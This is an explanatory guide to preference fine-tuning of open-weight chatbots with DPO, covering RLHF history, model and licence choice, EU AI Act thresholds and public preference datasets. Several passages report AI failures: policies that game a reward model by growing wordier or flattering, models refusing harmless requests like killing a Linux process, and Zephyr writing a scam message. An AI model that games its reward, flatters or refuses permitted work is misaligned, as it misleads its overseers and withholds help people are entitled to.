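# Fine-tuning open-weight chatbots on preference data without reinforcement-learning expertise

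## What preference fine-tuning is and where it came from

Preference fine-tuning further trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. Chatbot developers use preference fine-tuning mostly for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone and helpfulness.

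Teams outside the large AI companies can fine-tune an open-weight model on preference data, because its maker lets others download, run and alter its trained parameters under a licence. Until 2023 the standard method required reinforcement learning, which few of these teams knew how to run. Researchers at Stanford then introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which removed that requirement. Free software libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL package DPO so that a user supplies the preference pairs and a short script.

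### How a chat model is trained

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts well across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. Nathan Lambert, who helped build several of the models described below, gives an example in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and some remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on that base, responds with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

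Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first part of that conversion. People, or a stronger model, write example answers, and the model trains to imitate them token by token. It also learns its chat template, the special tokens and layout that mark whose turn it is. A chat model receives a whole conversation as one string of text, and only the template separates the customer's message from the bot's last reply. Templates differ between model families, so a model has to be used with the same template it was trained on.

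Preference fine-tuning depends heavily on the SFT that comes before it. When Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) skipped SFT in *Zephyr* and trained a base model directly on preference pairs, the model answered a riddle about a running race correctly but then kept printing empty turn markers instead of stopping.

Preference training comes next. Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that a pair of headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. One possible reply is: "I'm sorry they arrived broken. I can refund the full price to your card. Please send me your order number and a photo of the damage." Another is: "Refunds are subject to our terms and conditions, which you can find on our website." Both are grammatical, on topic and possibly true. A support worker marks the first as chosen and the second as rejected. The prompt and the two marked replies form one preference pair. Public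 datasets contain tens of thousands of such pairs.

### What a comparison adds to an example

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, a manager who could not draft the ideal reply to every complaint can usually say which of two drafts is better.

According to Lambert, preference training differs from SFT mainly in that it uses a bad reply as well as a good one and treats each reply as a whole. SFT on the first refund reply would raise the probability of its words one token at a time, but nothing in that data would mark the second reply as a tempting but bad answer.

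The label records which reply was preferred but not why. The chosen refund reply is both warmer and longer than the rejected one, so a model trained on many such pairs may learn to write longer replies as easily as warmer ones.

Tunstall and colleagues tested whether training on the rejected answers helps. They started from a model with 7 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT, and trained one version to imitate only the top-rated answers in a preference dataset and another on the pairs from the same dataset, using DPO. They scored the results with an LLM judge, a language model that replaces a human rater and either picks the better of two answers or grades a single answer. On MT-Bench, a test of 160 questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, the starting model scored 6.64, the imitation version 6.19 and the DPO version 7.00. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers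 to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, their win rates were 85.7, 78.5 and 86.1 percent, respectively. Training on pairs therefore did much better than imitating the top-rated answers. Its lead over the starting model is less certain, since the AlpacaEval difference is well inside the margin of error.

To test how far GPT-4 could be trusted as a judge, Rafailov and colleagues compared its verdicts on summaries with those of human volunteers. In one comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people 67 to 70 percent of the time, depending on its instructions, while people agreed with each other 65 percent of the time. With the simpler instructions, it also favored long, repetitive summaries more than people did.

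### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The recipe that made preference training famous came from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and used about 13,000 prompts with such answers for SFT. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. Finally, OpenAI trained the chat model on 31,000 further prompts, guided only by the reward model's scores. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

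This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the last step. PPO works in a loop. The model in training answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. The software subtracts a penalty from each score according to how far the model in training has drifted from its starting point, then changes that model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The updated model answers the next batch of prompts.

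Training uses four models. The policy is the chatbot being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and the drift penalty depends on comparing the two. The reward model supplies the scores. The value model estimates the final score of an unfinished answer, so that each update can reward doing better than expected. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes how the reward model is needed to train both the policy and the value model.

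The drift penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human opinion, and is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on. Training a policy to maximize the score tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. In *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert lists typical results: the score keeps rising while the answers get wordier or more flattering, or the model starts refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program).

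All this made RLHF a job for specialists. They had to train a reward model that stayed accurate as the chatbot was optimized against it, balance the penalty against the reward, and keep the value model accurate enough for the updates to be reliable. When answers got worse, any of these parts could be at fault. At OpenAI, PPO also lowered the model's scores on some public language tests, and the team had to mix ordinary pretraining updates back in to limit the drop. Outside the big laboratories, results were often poor. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly released dialogue model that others had trained with PPO, and could find no prompt or sampling setting at which it beat an untuned base model.

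Computing power cost less than data. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, gives OpenAI's figures for its largest model: 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for SFT, 60 for the PPO stage, and 3,640 for the original pretraining. PPO thus took about twelve times as much computation as SFT, but less than 2 percent as much as pretraining. *RLHF progress*, a late-2023 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, put the price of a comparison dataset broad enough to train a general reward model on the order of millions of dollars.

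### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023. They proved that the separate reward model is unnecessary, because an answer can be scored by how much training has raised or lowered its probability under the policy, relative to the reference model. Preference training then becomes a classification problem. For each pair, the software computes the probability of both answers under the policy and the reference model, then adjusts the policy to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

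DPO removes the reward model, the value model and the loop in which the policy generates text during training. It uses only two models, one of them frozen. According to Interconnects, a programmer who already had code for SFT could add the DPO loss in four to six lines.

DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset, whereas PPO scores what the model currently writes. DPO therefore doesn't directly correct a fault that no pair in the dataset covers, including one that appears partway through training. The first tests of DPO were also small. Rafailov and colleagues used models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that DPO did as well as PPO or better on film-review text, summaries and single-turn dialogue.

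### Zephyr and Tulu 2

No influential model used DPO for several months, until the autumn of 2023. Lambert attributes the change to the discovery of a better, lower learning rate, the setting that controls how much the parameters change at each update. The value that worked was 0.0000005, while many practitioners were used to about 0.0003, which is 600 times larger.

Zephyr, from a team at Hugging Face, was the first DPO model to draw wide attention. Tunstall and colleagues began with Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model, and ran SFT on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. For preferences they used UltraFeedback, a public set of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models and GPT-4's ratings of them. They took the best-rated answer as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected, with no human labelling at either stage. They trained with TRL, and runs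 typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback.

That comparison somewhat overstates Zephyr's quality. GPT-4 both rated the training data and scored the test, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 favours models trained on its output. Zephyr was also much weaker than the commercial models in mathematics and coding. The researchers left safety out of the project. When asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one and added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes.

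A few weeks later the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, showed that the recipe also worked on larger models. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied Zephyr's settings to three sizes of Llama 2 and called the result Tulu 2. The 70-billion-parameter version worked on the first attempt, which the writer of Interconnects said had never happened before in their career. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 86.6 to 95.1 percent, and the two smaller models gained about 11 points each. General knowledge scores hardly changed. Question answering across languages got worse at every size, and the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 53.6 to 35.8, a loss that English-only tests would not have detected.

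Zephyr had made it feasible for a small team to fine-tune a model of 7 billion parameters, but the largest Tulu 2 run used a 512-core TPU system, Google's equivalent of a GPU cluster, for about seven days.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lowers hardware costs further. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter of the model, and tracking those updates takes several times as much memory as the model does. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. A variant called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights. Türkoğlu cites a 65-billion-parameter model that its developers tuned this way in under 48 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one large GPU. These methods can reduce the model's quality. When Ivison and colleagues used QLoRA for SFT, their models were on average 10 percent worse than with full fine-tuning at the smallest size and 3 percent worse at the largest,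 with a wider gap on open-ended writing. They did not try QLoRA with DPO.

### After the turn to checkable tasks

DPO dominated open post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, through 2024. Research then moved to tasks where a program can check the answer. In mathematics, the program compares the final number with the known solution, and in coding it runs the tests, so reinforcement learning no longer needs a learned reward model that the policy can fool. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous in 2025 with its R1 models. Türkoğlu reports that one of them, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a competition mathematics test during training. The usual algorithm is GRPO, a relative of PPO that brings back the sampling loop but has no value model.

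Developers still rely on preferences for behaviour that no program can check, such as whether a reply to an unhappy customer is tactful. *Tulu 3* combines preferences with automatic checks. Its released checkpoints include one model after SFT, the next after DPO, and the final one after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Several developers of open models were still using DPO or a close variant in the second half of 2025. In *Lecture 6* of his course, Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 as examples. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories now have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

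The software followed the same course. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) announces the library's first version with a formal promise of stability. The promise covers training methods including SFT, DPO and GRPO, but not PPO.

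## Deciding whether to tune, and choosing a model and licence

A DPO run is now cheap enough that a team can start one before checking whether it needs to. Many chatbot problems have simpler fixes, and the starting model and its licence limit what the team can later do with the result.

### Why teams adapt open-weight models

A company that rents a closed model sends prompts to the vendor's servers through an interface called an API. The company can steer the model with written instructions, but the vendor decides how to train it, which requests it declines and when to replace it. With an open-weight model, the company makes these decisions. A pharmacy, for example, might want its internal chatbot to discuss overdose thresholds with staff, which a general-purpose assistant may refuse to do. A team that tunes a model can also weaken its refusals by accident.

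Some companies also cannot send customer conversations to an outside vendor. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta cannot see the inputs or outputs of a Llama model that someone else has downloaded unless they share them. A team that rents an open model from a hosting service still sends its data to that service, so it gets full privacy only on machines it controls.

Meta charges much less to customers who let it use their data to improve its products, which suggests how much customer data can be worth to a vendor. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) lists the company's hosted model Muse Spark 1.2 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, or $0.10 and $0.20 for customers who allow this use of their data.

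Tuning can also make each answer cheaper. API customers pay for every token of the prompt, including instructions and examples repeated with each question. A tuned model has already learned some of the behaviour they specify, so its prompt can be shorter. The job site Indeed cut its prompt tokens by 80 percent by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain to job seekers why a vacancy suited them, according to OpenAI. Indeed went from sending fewer than a million of these messages a month to roughly 20 million.

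A team that hosts its own model pays by the hour instead of by the token. Suppose a rented GPU costs $2 an hour, or about $1,460 a month, and each query uses 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. At Muse Spark 1.2's ordinary price, a query costs about a third of a cent, so the GPU is cheaper above roughly 440,000 queries a month. At the data-sharing price, the break-even point is about 6 million. A business with a few thousand queries a month will therefore rarely save money by hosting. These figures exclude staff time, and a model small enough for one GPU is weaker than Muse Spark.

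A vendor can end a fine-tuning service that its customers depend on, as OpenAI began to do in 2026. OpenAI's service included DPO, for which customers uploaded preference pairs and OpenAI trained and hosted the model. The software company Tessl points out that OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses in 2025. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed the service to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July, it stopped new training by those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

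OpenAI customers can use their existing tuned models only until OpenAI retires the underlying models. It will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and every version tuned from them on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is normally six. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but by then customers will no longer be able to start a tuning job on any model. They also cannot download the weights they paid to train, so they keep only their data. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether they had wasted their money on tuning GPT-4.1 mini.

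No vendor can switch off a downloaded model in this way, provided the team keeps its own copy. In its FAQ, Meta recommends Llama 3.3 70B as a replacement to someone who could no longer find Llama 3.1 70B on the company's download page. The replacement would be of little use to a team that had tuned the older model with LoRA and saved only the small added matrices, because those matrices work only with the weights they were trained on.

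### What preference pairs can fix

Tessl links OpenAI's decision to improvements in general models, which now need less fine-tuning. A team should therefore try written instructions first, because it can change them in minutes and withdraw them if they make things worse.

Preference pairs are most useful when a model already gives good answers some of the time. DPO can then make those answers more frequent. Together AI, a company that hosts and tunes open models, recommends DPO for polishing a model that already works, or for reducing a specific failure by using examples of it as the rejected answers. OpenAI's DPO guide suggests using it to fix summaries that miss the important points and chat messages in the wrong tone.

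The shop chatbot from the refund example might write five paragraphs where two sentences would do, or sound cold when a customer complains. Both faults are easy to show in a preference pair, and so are mistakes about which requests to decline. If the bot diagnoses a customer's earache, the team can mark a reply that suggests seeing a doctor as chosen and the diagnosis as rejected. The team also needs pairs in which a helpful answer is chosen over a refusal, for example when a customer asks about safe listening volume, or the bot may learn to decline any request that mentions ears.

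Preference pairs are a poor way to teach the bot that customers have 30 days to return a product. The model would need many examples to learn the number reliably, and would keep giving it after the shop changed its policy. Retrieval suits this problem better. When a customer asks about returns, the software looks up the current policy and adds it to the prompt. Preference training can still improve how the bot uses that policy, for example by favouring replies that follow it over replies that promise an exception.

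SFT is the better choice when the model hardly ever produces an acceptable answer, for example when it must write requests in the format of the shop's own order system or answer in a language it handles badly. Of the two methods, only SFT works when the team has good answers but no bad ones to pair with them. For material unlike the model's original training data, Together AI advises running SFT on the preferred answers and then continuing with DPO, and OpenAI gives similar advice. Neither company publishes measurements with this advice, and both had a commercial interest in selling training runs. The advice is consistent with what happened when the Zephyr team skipped SFT, although they started from a base model.

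A team can often tell which remedy it needs by writing the best prompt it can, running it on a hundred real customer questions and sampling several answers to each. If nearly all the answers are good, it doesn't need to tune. If the same question gets both good and bad answers, the problem suits DPO, and the team can use those answers as its first preference pairs. If the answers get facts wrong, the team probably needs retrieval, and if none of the answers are good, it probably needs SFT or a stronger model.

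Few companies have published first-hand accounts of using DPO on a working chatbot with figures for customers or costs. Most published results come from model developers such as Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, who report benchmark scores. Indeed tuned a closed model before OpenAI offered preference training, so its figures are not evidence for DPO. They also come from OpenAI's announcement of new fine-tuning features, which would be unlikely to include a failed project. A team that needs to justify the expense will have to run its own trial.

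### Base model, SFT checkpoint or chat model

Most open-weight families include a base model and a finished chat model. A few developers also release the checkpoint that comes between them, after SFT.

The finished chat model is usually the best starting point for changing a chatbot's tone. It already uses a chat template, follows a conversation over several turns and declines many dangerous requests, so the team needs only enough preference pairs to change what it dislikes. But the model's maker has already done preference training, often followed by reinforcement learning, and further training can undo part of that work.

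Starting from an SFT checkpoint lets a team replace the maker's preference training with its own. A team using the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 or its fully open OLMo family can compare its DPO run with the institute's from the same starting point. However, the team's preference pairs have to cover everything the chatbot should do, including how it should refuse. Starting from a base model takes even more work, because the team also has to supply the SFT data.

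Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, complicate the choice. Most public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, contain answers without reasoning. Training a reasoning model on these pairs teaches it to answer immediately, although customers will use it in a mode where it reasons first. The improvement may not carry over to that mode, and the model may start to skip or shorten its reasoning.

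Including the reasoning in each pair avoids that mismatch, but DPO computes one probability for the whole output, so a 2,000-token reasoning passage can outweigh a 100-token answer. If the worker who labelled the pair read only the two answers, most of the training signal comes from text that nobody judged. The reasoning also uses up context. On Together AI's service, a long-context LoRA run splits the available context equally between the two answers, so a model with a 32,000-token context has 16,000 tokens for each answer, including any reasoning.

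A model without a reasoning stage is simpler for a first project on tone or length. The Allen Institute, for instance, publishes separate instruct and thinking versions of Olmo 3. If the only suitable model can answer with or without reasoning, the team can switch reasoning off before generating and labelling its preference pairs, and leave it off in the finished chatbot.

### How large a model to choose

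Memory limits the size of model that can be tuned. A parameter normally takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes just to load. Full fine-tuning with the usual optimizer takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, before counting the reference model and the text in each batch. With LoRA, the 16 gigabytes of frozen weights account for most of the fixed memory use, so an 8-billion-parameter model can be tuned on a single data-centre GPU.

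The memory needed to run a model can be a poor guide to the memory needed to train it. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) puts the memory for running Muse Glimmer at about 55 gigabytes, or under 20 after Meta compressed each weight to four bits. Full fine-tuning would take about 480 gigabytes, at 16 bytes per parameter.

The gap is wider for Muse Spark Open, the largest model Meta has released in the Muse family. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that it has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. This saves computation, but the hardware still has to hold all 816 billion. Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run the model, but training it requires a large cluster. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026)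 announces support for it in TorchTitan, a library for training across many GPUs, and names SFT and reinforcement learning as the supported methods.

A small team will usually do best with the smallest model that gives acceptable answers when prompted well, because a smaller model makes it more practical to repeat a run several times with different settings. If the small model misunderstands customers' questions, preference pairs are unlikely to make up for the missing ability, and a larger model is the better choice.

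### The open-weight models available at the end of 2026

Llama was the natural starting point for outside developers for much of the period after Meta launched it in February 2023. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) recounts that Llama gave developers high-performing models to download and modify, and gave Meta influence while its rivals earned more by selling access. In April 2026, Meta released the first Muse Spark as a closed model. *Life After Llama* reports concern among developers who had built projects on the open models.

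In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight model in more than a year, and it followed with Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the return to open weights partly to the rising cost of running AI and to companies' desire to control the models they use. Llama 3 and Llama 4 are still on Meta's developer site beside the Muse models, but Meta's new work has gone into Muse.

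Llama 3.1 is old but can still be a reasonable choice for a first DPO project, because Tulu 3's published data and settings are for that model. The drawback is that the Llama family may receive no further versions.

Among models of about 30 billion parameters, the main alternatives to Muse Glimmer include Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Meta compared Glimmer with Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B on about two dozen benchmarks, and SiliconANGLE reports that Glimmer came first on half of them. That makes the three roughly level, at least on tests chosen and run by Glimmer's own developer. Glimmer's wins included online research, code generation and the analysis of scientific charts, which don't show how well a model handles an unhappy customer. Users can also set how much reasoning Glimmer does, so a team tuning it has to choose that setting before collecting preference pairs.

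Unlike the developers of the other models, the Allen Institute publishes OLMo's training data and code along with the weights. This helps a team find out whether an unwanted behaviour came from its own preference pairs or was already in the model.

Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin. He places it near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two other Chinese models from the summer. By his count, without Muse Spark Open and one other American model released that week, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. He also finds that Western models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and performance. These rankings matter less to a team tuning a support chatbot, which must choose among much smaller models than these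 and can test them on its own questions.

### What the licences require

A tuned model remains subject to the licence of the model it started from. This includes checkpoints that other people have tuned and uploaded, even if the uploader names a different licence. The table lists the main terms, and those for Muse Spark Open come from Lambert's summary.

| Term | Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Muse Spark Open | Apache 2.0 |
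|---|---|---|---|
| Label on products | "Built with Llama" | "Built with Muse" | None |
| Who needs a separate licence | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when Meta released the version | Companies with revenue over $20 million a month | Nobody |
| Use of outputs to train another model | Allowed, but the name of a distributed model must begin with "Llama" | Same restrictions as the model itself; legally unclear for synthetic data | No conditions |
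| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | No |

Llama's user limit affects only a few of the world's largest companies, but it counts the users of all their products and their affiliates' products, even if few people use the chatbot. Meta exempts anyone who receives Llama 3.2 as part of another company's finished product. The revenue limit for Muse Spark Open affects far more companies. It also covers the whole business, and many retail chains exceed $20 million a month ($240 million a year) without earning anything from AI. Meta describes these as "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. According to Lambert, the licence allows internal research and internal applications.

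The labelling and naming rules are easy to break by accident. Meta accepts "Built with Llama" in the first few sentences of an about page, but not in a footnote or on the last page of a long article. The naming rule can also apply to a model that contains no Llama weights. If a team uses Llama to write answers for its preference pairs, trains a Qwen model on them and releases that model, the model's name has to start with "Llama". Lambert notes that almost nobody complied when Meta and the Chinese developer of Kimi asked for product labels, and he expects Meta to pursue only flagrant violations of the Muse licence. No court has yet tested that licence, and a company with a legal department may still find the uncertainty harder to accept than a hobbyist would.

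Meta also does not license its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, to companies or individuals based in the European Union. All the Llama 4 models are multimodal, so a retailer based in Germany cannot tune one, although it can buy a chatbot from an American company that has tuned one. The restriction does not cover text-only models such as Llama 3.1 8B.

Apache 2.0, a standard licence for open-source software, avoids most of these problems. It permits commercial use, modification and redistribution, and includes a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. Anyone who distributes a modified version has to include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. These duties do not apply to a company that only runs the chatbot on its own servers, because it distributes nothing.

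Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The Allen Institute uses the same licence for OLMo, and Alibaba uses it for many Qwen models. However, licences can differ within a model family. Most sizes of Qwen2.5 came under Apache 2.0, but the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions had their own licences.

### When tuning makes a team a provider under EU law

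The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most of the models above, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Kitson notes that the Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some of the documentation unless they pose systemic risks, and that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's global turnover.

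Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a team that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into training the original. The team's duties as a provider then cover only the modification, and include documenting the change and the new training data.

Preference tuning falls far below this threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token: two to run the model forward and four to work out how to change the parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

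6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

Now suppose a team tunes it on 62,000 preference pairs averaging 1,000 tokens each, or 62 million tokens in total:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (62 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ operations

The original training took about 240,000 times as much computation as the team's run, so the team could repeat its run about 80,000 times before reaching one third of the original amount. DPO also has to run the reference model forward, which adds two operations per parameter per token and brings the total to about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

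If the team cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model's training took, the guidelines set the threshold for a model without systemic risk at one third of 10²³ operations, thousands of times more than this run. The Commission can revise the guidelines without amending the Act, so a company should check the current version, but the threshold would have to fall enormously to affect an ordinary DPO project.

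The threshold concerns only the duties attached to models. A company that offers a chatbot to the public also has duties under the Act's rules for AI systems, such as making sure people know they are talking to a machine. These apply however little computation the company used for tuning.

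## Choosing, checking and building the preference data

Once a team has a starting model, it can download preference pairs, make its own, or combine the two. Public datasets are free and large, but their questions and preferences come from other people. Pairs made from the team's own questions fit the job better but take more work. Either way, the team has to check the pairs, because DPO trains on every label as if it were correct.

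### Where the public datasets come from

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022, is the oldest dataset still in wide use and contains about 170,000 comparisons. Paid workers chatted with Anthropic's models and received two replies at each turn. In most conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the others they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which the dataset lists as rejected. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time. The replies come from models several generations old, so even a chosen reply can be worse than one from a current 8-billion-parameter model.

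UltraFeedback, which was used to train Zephyr, contains answers from 17 models, rated by GPT-4 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each prompt has four rated answers, which have to be turned into a pair, and the versions available online do this in different ways.

For HelpSteer2 (2024), Nvidia had more than 1,000 human annotators score two answers to each of about 10,000 prompts for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), which has about 40,000 examples, annotators compared the two answers directly. The newer dataset also covers programming, science and languages other than English.

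The Allen Institute's Tulu 3 mixture has about 273,000 pairs from more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback. Several strong models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The institute labelled the highest-scoring answer "chosen" and a lower-scoring one "rejected". *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's scoring at about $10,000.

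*Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolci Instruct DPO, a dataset the institute built for its Olmo 3 models, making some of the pairs without a judge. In many pairs, the chosen answer comes from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model usually answers better. The institute added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Because larger models also write longer answers, among the chat and multi-turn pairs it kept only those whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

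Most of these datasets don't include reasons for the preferences, but Meta's Community Alignment dataset includes them for 44 percent of its annotations. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected the dataset's 233,319 comparisons for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

### Five datasets under the same training

Developers usually test a new dataset with their own model and settings, which makes published results hard to compare. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five datasets by training the same models on each and keeping each model's settings fixed. The datasets are UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, the Tulu 3 mixture, a general collection named after ORPO (a relative of DPO), and Code-Preference-Pairs, in which the rejected answer is a program with bugs deliberately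 inserted.

The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks for two models that had already been through SFT. The researchers later made UltraMix, a filtered combination of the five datasets.

| Training data | Approximate pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | None | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,700 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
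| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO collection | 44,000 | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 273,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The Tulu 3 mixture also did best of the five original datasets on six further models. It is less clear whether UltraFeedback or the ORPO collection came second, because their scores are swapped between the paper's summary and its detailed results for at least four of those models.

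Dataset size accounts for some of these differences. Each run on the two models in the table made one pass through the data with 128 pairs per update, so a model received 83 updates from HelpSteer2 and about 2,100 from the Tulu 3 mixture. The settings also came from the Tulu 3 project, and HelpSteer2 might do better with several passes or a higher learning rate.

Average scores can obscure the harm narrow data does to some abilities. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7 percent, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1 percent. Qwen had no comparable loss. A shop that trains a chatbot only on refund conversations could weaken its other abilities in the same way, so the shop should test some of them afterwards.

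The 14 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following precise instructions, but not tone or how well a model handles a conversation. The ranking is therefore useful to a team that wants a capable general assistant, but is little help in choosing a dataset to make a support bot more tactful.

### Wrong labels and the UltraMix filter

Djuhera and colleagues then scored the answers in every pair with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the model gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful paragraph.

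This does not mean that 20 to 30 percent of the labels are wrong, because many pairs are close calls and reward models make mistakes too. This reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, so it was not a fully independent check on that dataset. People also disagree about such answers. The UltraFeedback paper reported that human judges agreed with its labels 59 to 68 percent of the time.

Still, removing the disputed pairs raised the average score for all five datasets on both Llama and Qwen by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though the models trained on less data.

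To build UltraMix, the researchers used a language model to label every prompt for clarity, difficulty and type of task. They kept pairs whose prompt was clear and not very easy, and whose chosen answer outscored the rejected one. They also dropped pairs whose chosen answer scored in the lowest quarter of its dataset, applied a much stricter cutoff to the code pairs, and removed duplicate prompts. This left 170,000 pairs. Llama averaged 54.16 when trained on them, barely above its average with the Tulu 3 mixture.

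The filters had removed too many ordinary information and reasoning questions. The researchers put back 17,000 pairs, mainly mathematics and code, which raised Llama's average score to 55.36. They then added 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with less polished prompts, and the average rose to 56.04. Because they changed the recipe after seeing the first benchmark results and tested it on the same benchmarks, these scores probably overstate the final mixture's quality somewhat. But it also beat the Tulu 3 mixture on all six additional models, with 30 percent less data.

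Applied alone to the combined datasets, neither the reward filter nor the prompt filter matched the unfiltered Tulu 3 mixture. Llama scored 51.74 with the reward filter and 53.29 with the prompt filter. On HelpSteer3, keeping only the pairs with the largest difference in reward lowered Llama's average from 51.53 to 50.45, while removing only the pairs in the wrong order raised it to 52.25. For a team with one dataset, the sensible first step is therefore to drop the pairs whose order looks wrong and check that this hasn't removed most of one kind of question.

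### Errors and terms of use

Argilla, a data-labelling company, discovered UltraFeedback's best-known error in late 2023 by reading examples. Some answers had the top overall score of 10 even though GPT-4's written critique was scathing. In the first release, 2,628 answers had a score of 10, and many of them should have had a 1. Anyone who built pairs from the overall score therefore marked some of the worst answers as chosen. UltraFeedback's makers corrected the scores at the end of December 2023. A team can avoid the error by using a copy newer than that or by building its pairs from the four separate ratings.

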